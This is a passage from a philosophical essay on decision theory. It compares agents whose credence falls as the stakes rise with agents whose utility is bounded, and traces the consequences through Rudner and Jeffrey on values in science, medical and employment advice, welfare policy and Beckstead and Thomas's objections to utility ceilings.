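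A critic of encroachment can explain the telephone call without supposing that the caller's beliefs change. Her credence that the pharmacy is open can stay at 0.95. If calling is one unit of trouble and a wasted trip would be five, the expected loss from not calling is 0.25, so the call isn't worth making. If a wasted trip would be 5,000 units, the expected loss is 250, and she should call. Defenders of encroachment reply that people don't constantly calculate with probabilities. On their view, people need beliefs they can simply rely on, and how much evidence they need before relying on one depends on what could go wrong.

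Even if the defenders are right, they haven't justified a falling credence. When a lot is at stake, encroachment makes it harder to believe either that the mugger is honest or that he is a fraud. The falling-credence agent, instead of suspending judgement, becomes more certain that the mugger won't pay as the promise grows.

One could argue instead that high stakes oblige a person to consider possibilities she would otherwise ignore, which may change her credence. Savage made a similar allowance for the man who thinks harder about his eggs when the prize is a dollar. But careful thought can raise a credence as well as lower it. For example, someone who investigates the mugger because so much is at stake might discover that he is rich.

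### The physician and the veterinarian

Philosophers of science have had a parallel argument about whether scientists can leave values to other people. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how low the probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project's scientists would detonate the first atomic bomb.

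Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The vaccine's use is not part of the hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus, so the laboratory cannot say how bad it would be to wrongly accept it.

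Suppose using a clean batch brings one unit of benefit, while using a contaminated one does 9 units of harm if the patient is a monkey and 999 if the patient is a child. The batch is worth using if the probability that it is clean exceeds the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. This threshold is 0.9 for the monkey and 0.999 for the child. If the laboratory reports a probability of 0.99, the veterinarian is right to use the batch and the physician is right not to.

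The laboratory could not get the same result by accepting or rejecting the hypothesis once for everybody. Jeffrey objected that applying the strictest standard to every use would be wrong for all the less demanding ones. A laboratory that reported 0.85 out of concern for children would make the same mistake, because the veterinarian would throw away vaccine he should use.

### The doctor's probabilities and the patient's values

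Patients and doctors divide the work in a similar way. Drèze notes a common claim that medical decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utility, and gives this as a reason to identify the two separately. A patient who knows little about surgery can rely on the surgeon's opinion of the risks and still judge the possible outcomes by their own values.

This works only if the probabilities and the utilities really are separate. Suppose an operation gives a patient nine more good years if it succeeds and none if it fails. The ordinary probability of success is one half. Under the penalty that matches the utility function *x*/(1 + *x*), a falling-credence agent would put it at 1 in 11. The table gives the number of certain years that would be exactly as good as the operation:

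| Probability of success | Years valued at face value | Years valued at *x*/(1 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 1/11 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

A falling-credence agent and a bounded-utility agent both value the operation at 0.82 years, or about ten months. But if we combine one agent's probability with the other's utility, the value may be four and a half years or about a month.

Suppose the patient is the falling-credence agent. The doctor observes how he bets on uncertain events and assumes, as in Savage's method, that his probabilities don't vary with the payoff. She infers that his utility function is *x*/(1 + *x*), combines it with her own probability of one half, and advises him to choose a drug that guarantees two good years over the operation. But he values every year equally, so given her probability the operation is better for him. As Dillenberger and colleagues warn, an expert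 who mistakes a pessimist for a standard Savage agent will overestimate his risk aversion. If the patient is an optimist, the expert will underestimate it.

She could avoid the mistake by asking him to suppose that the operation has an even chance of success, provided he can set his doubts aside while he answers.

The doctor may instead be the falling-credence agent. She tells the patient that the operation has a 1 in 11 chance of success, a figure she has lowered because so many good years are at stake. If he has bounded utility, he applies his own caution to a figure that already includes hers, and would give up the operation for two certain months. If she had given him the ordinary probability, he would have wanted at least ten months.

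Employers can run into the same difficulty. The economists Simon Grant and Edi Karni, cited by Dillenberger and colleagues, argue that an employer who misreads an employee's probabilities and utilities may offer her a contract that she accepts but that gives her no incentive to do what the employer wants.

Suppose a saleswoman values the chance of a bonus as much as £10 of certain pay. She may think she has 1 chance in 10 of a bonus worth £100 to her, or an even chance of one worth £20. Working harder would raise her chance by 10 percentage points and cost her the equivalent of £5. The extra chance is worth £10 to her in the first case and £2 in the second. If the employer wrongly assumes the first case, she will sign the contract but won't work harder.

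How hard she chooses to work reveals something that her acceptance of the contract did not. Drèze uses the same idea to separate probability from utility. In his example, a sailor can take on a volunteer crew to reduce the risk of losing his mast in a storm, or wait for tomorrow's forecast before deciding. An observer can sometimes work out the sailor's probabilities and utilities from how he values bets when the chances change. This method helps when utilities vary with the state, as Mr Smith's do, but Drèze assumes that the probabilities don't change with the bet, so an observer still can't tell which of our two agents the sailor is.

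### Can scientists report probabilities without values?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports the original hypothesis to degree *p*, and must therefore have decided that her grounds for accepting it are good enough. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. Having a credence of 0.99 is not the same as accepting the statement that 0.99 is the right credence.

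But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. The view would require a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and even then the theory would be hard to apply. His picture is also not much like actual science. Textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without adding how probable they are.

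In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion about scientists who advise policymakers. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and completes his second argument by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

Suppose a scientist's credence that a dam will hold is between 0.88 and 0.93, and an official form lets her choose only "likely" or "very likely", with the cutoff at 0.9. Her evidence doesn't determine which box to tick, so she may reasonably consider what would happen if the town relied on her answer. Her values then play a role in what she reports, but this gives her no reason to change her private credence.

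The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks that values can enter the probabilities themselves. Parker reconstructs his argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* as follows. Climate scientists derive probabilities from the spread of different computer models' predictions, which depend on many earlier choices about how to build the models. Scientists have worked harder on predicting surface temperature and drought than on the height of some layer of the upper atmosphere, because people care more about temperature and drought. The choices go back decades and interact in complicated ways, so nobody can now calculate what the probabilities would have been without them.

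Parker accepts that social values have some influence of this kind but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. When the evidence doesn't favour one way of building a model, scientists may choose a method because they already have the computer code, or because they understand one process better than another. These are practical reasons rather than views about what would be good for society.

She also points out that Jeffrey's followers never denied that values affect which evidence people collect. They claim that values shouldn't affect how we judge the evidence we have. A prior built from a utility function, like the one that let Ada's love of opera lower her credence, would violate this requirement by design. A climate scientist who learns that her priorities have distorted a model has a reason to correct it, whereas Ada would be following her own rule for setting priors.

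*The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues against keeping Jeffrey's rule, saying that philosophers should replace the ideal of value-free science with a different ideal to protect expert reasoning. Still, we can use values to decide how much evidence is enough without treating them as evidence.

### Welfare and policy

A government that tries to judge people's welfare from their choices faces the doctor's problem on a larger scale. Strzalecki raised this problem for multiplier preferences, where either fear of the worst case or a more cautious utility function explains the same choices. In a passage that Dillenberger and colleagues quote, he warns that policy advice based on such a model would rest on "a somewhat arbitrary choice of the representation". Different representations could lead to different judgements of welfare, and the government could not determine from the observed choices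 which one to use.

Suppose a planner infers people's utilities from the risks they take and wants to maximize total utility. One resident has 99 units of some good and another has none. If both are falling-credence agents who value every unit equally, moving one unit from the first to the second leaves total utility at 99. If both are bounded-utility agents, the move raises it from 0.99 to about 1.49. The residents take the same risks under either description, but the planner has a strong case for redistribution only under the second.

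An economist might fairly object to the planner's method on the grounds that utilities inferred from risky choices were never meant to measure well-being, but this doesn't help the planner decide whether to inform people or leave them alone. Better information might help residents who refuse a sound investment because they underestimate its chance of success, but it won't help those who know the odds and refuse because they have little use for the extra money.

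### Counting lives

The choice of description matters most in ethics, because the units may be people. Suppose a man and a woman both decline to fund a project with a tiny chance of saving 10²⁰ lives. The woman has bounded utility and says that further lives beyond some number add almost no value, while the man says that every life counts fully but that such numbers are rarely at stake.

His answer sounds better. Beckstead and Thomas note that, on the usual understanding of utilitarianism, helping *n* people is *n* times as good as helping one, and adding concern for equality or for the worst off doesn't automatically put a ceiling on value. She could avoid saying that later lives matter less by calling her utility function an attitude to risk. Each life would then be equally valuable, but she would be extremely unwilling to gamble with lives. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such extreme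 caution is plausible.

They describe several costs of a ceiling. One concerns a raffle with a 0.1 chance of drawing a golden ticket, which activates a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An improved mechanism saves 10,000 lives, but fails 1 per cent of the time and then saves only 999. Each further change multiplies the lives saved on success by ten and reduces the lives saved on failure by one, while the failure rate stays the same. Each change seems a clear improvement, since the tenfold gain is 99 times as likely as the loss of one life. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody.

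Someone whose utility has an upper limit eventually has to turn down a larger payoff. If *n* lives have a utility of *n*/(1,000 + *n*), she will refuse to go from a billion lives to ten billion, because the mechanism would then save 993 people instead of 994 if it failed.

A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on what has happened far away. Suppose *n* good lives have a utility of *n*/(1 billion + *n*), and the total includes everyone who has ever lived. Adding a million good lives to an otherwise empty universe would be about a million times better than adding them after a trillion good lives had been lived in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that relieving extreme poverty could be trivial because things went well in those galaxies long ago.

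The strange results also arise at ordinary probabilities. A person can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second raises the happy years to 10⁸⁰ and adds one second to the misery. If *x* happy years have a utility of *x*/(1 + *x*), the additional years are worth about 10⁻¹⁰ units. If a second of misery is as bad as the first second of happiness is good, the extra second lowers utility by about 3 × 10⁻⁸ units, which outweighs the additional years, so she takes the first bet.

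A ceiling on utility doesn't even prevent people from pursuing unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was just as happy, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose the probability of a conspiracy is one in a million. Suppose also that if the past was good, the world is so near the ceiling that each benefit adds only a quadrillionth of the utility it would add after a bad past. Helping 100 people only if the conspiracy is real then has ten times the expected utility of helping ten billion people only if it isn't.

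The man doesn't escape these results by describing himself differently. If his choices match the woman's, he also refuses the better mechanism and takes the first bet on the coin. To make those choices, he must doubt raffles and coins as well as muggers. If he doubted only strangers, he would take the devil's swaps on the deathbed until he had almost no chance of living.

The man has a further problem if the vast world is real. Suppose the ordinary credence that the project will save 10²⁰ lives is 1 in 1,000, and each successful experiment doubles the odds. After ten successes, the woman thinks the project will more likely than not work. The man needs 77 successes to reach the same view, because his credence started at about 1 in 10²³. Until then, he is wrong about the world because so many lives are at stake. Their choices still match, so they would begin funding the project at the same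 point.

If they refuse and later learn that the project would have worked, their regrets should also differ. By his own standards, he has failed to save 10²⁰ people who all counted fully, whereas she values the loss as not much worse than failing to save a far smaller number. She can therefore look back more calmly, although many people would say that this calm shows what is wrong with the ceiling.

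She may also be unsure that there is a ceiling. Suppose she gives 1 per cent credence to the view that every life counts fully, and combines moral views by expected utility. One per cent of an unlimited value is still unlimited, so a large enough promise will persuade her. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach to moral uncertainty, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless. To avoid this, she would need to be completely certain of the ceiling or handle her doubts differently.

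### Does the adjustment express what the person thinks?

Anyone who adjusts a credence or a utility in order to refuse the mugger faces a blunt objection. Suppose someone says that an outcome is worth 4 million units and that she has a 1 in 2 million chance of getting it, but she won't give up one unit for that chance. By her own figures, the chance is worth two units, so either she doesn't trust the probability or the outcome isn't worth 4 million units to her. She should correct whichever figure is wrong instead of inventing a rule to hide her disagreement with it.

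The retort is right that a utility of 4 million means, by definition, a willingness to give up as much as two units for that chance. However, it assumes that people already have settled utilities. Most have a mixture of desires and principles, such as the principle that similar people matter equally, and these may conflict when the numbers are enormous. Someone who introduces a ceiling may be deciding which principle to abandon rather than misreporting a utility function she already had.

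A person who refuses to pay can tell which correction to make by asking whether he would pay if the odds were guaranteed. If he would still refuse to pay $100 for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving lives, however many, doubt about the odds isn't his reason, and he should admit that he doesn't value those lives without limit. If he would pay, he can keep valuing them without limit, but he should give evidence for doubting the odds.

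The test may be hard to answer honestly. Beckstead and Thomas point out that people can't easily grasp such large payoffs, and that in any realistic case they would wonder whether someone was tricking them or they were hallucinating. These doubts may persist even when a philosopher tells them the odds are guaranteed, so someone who concludes from the test that he hardly cares may simply not have believed the philosopher.
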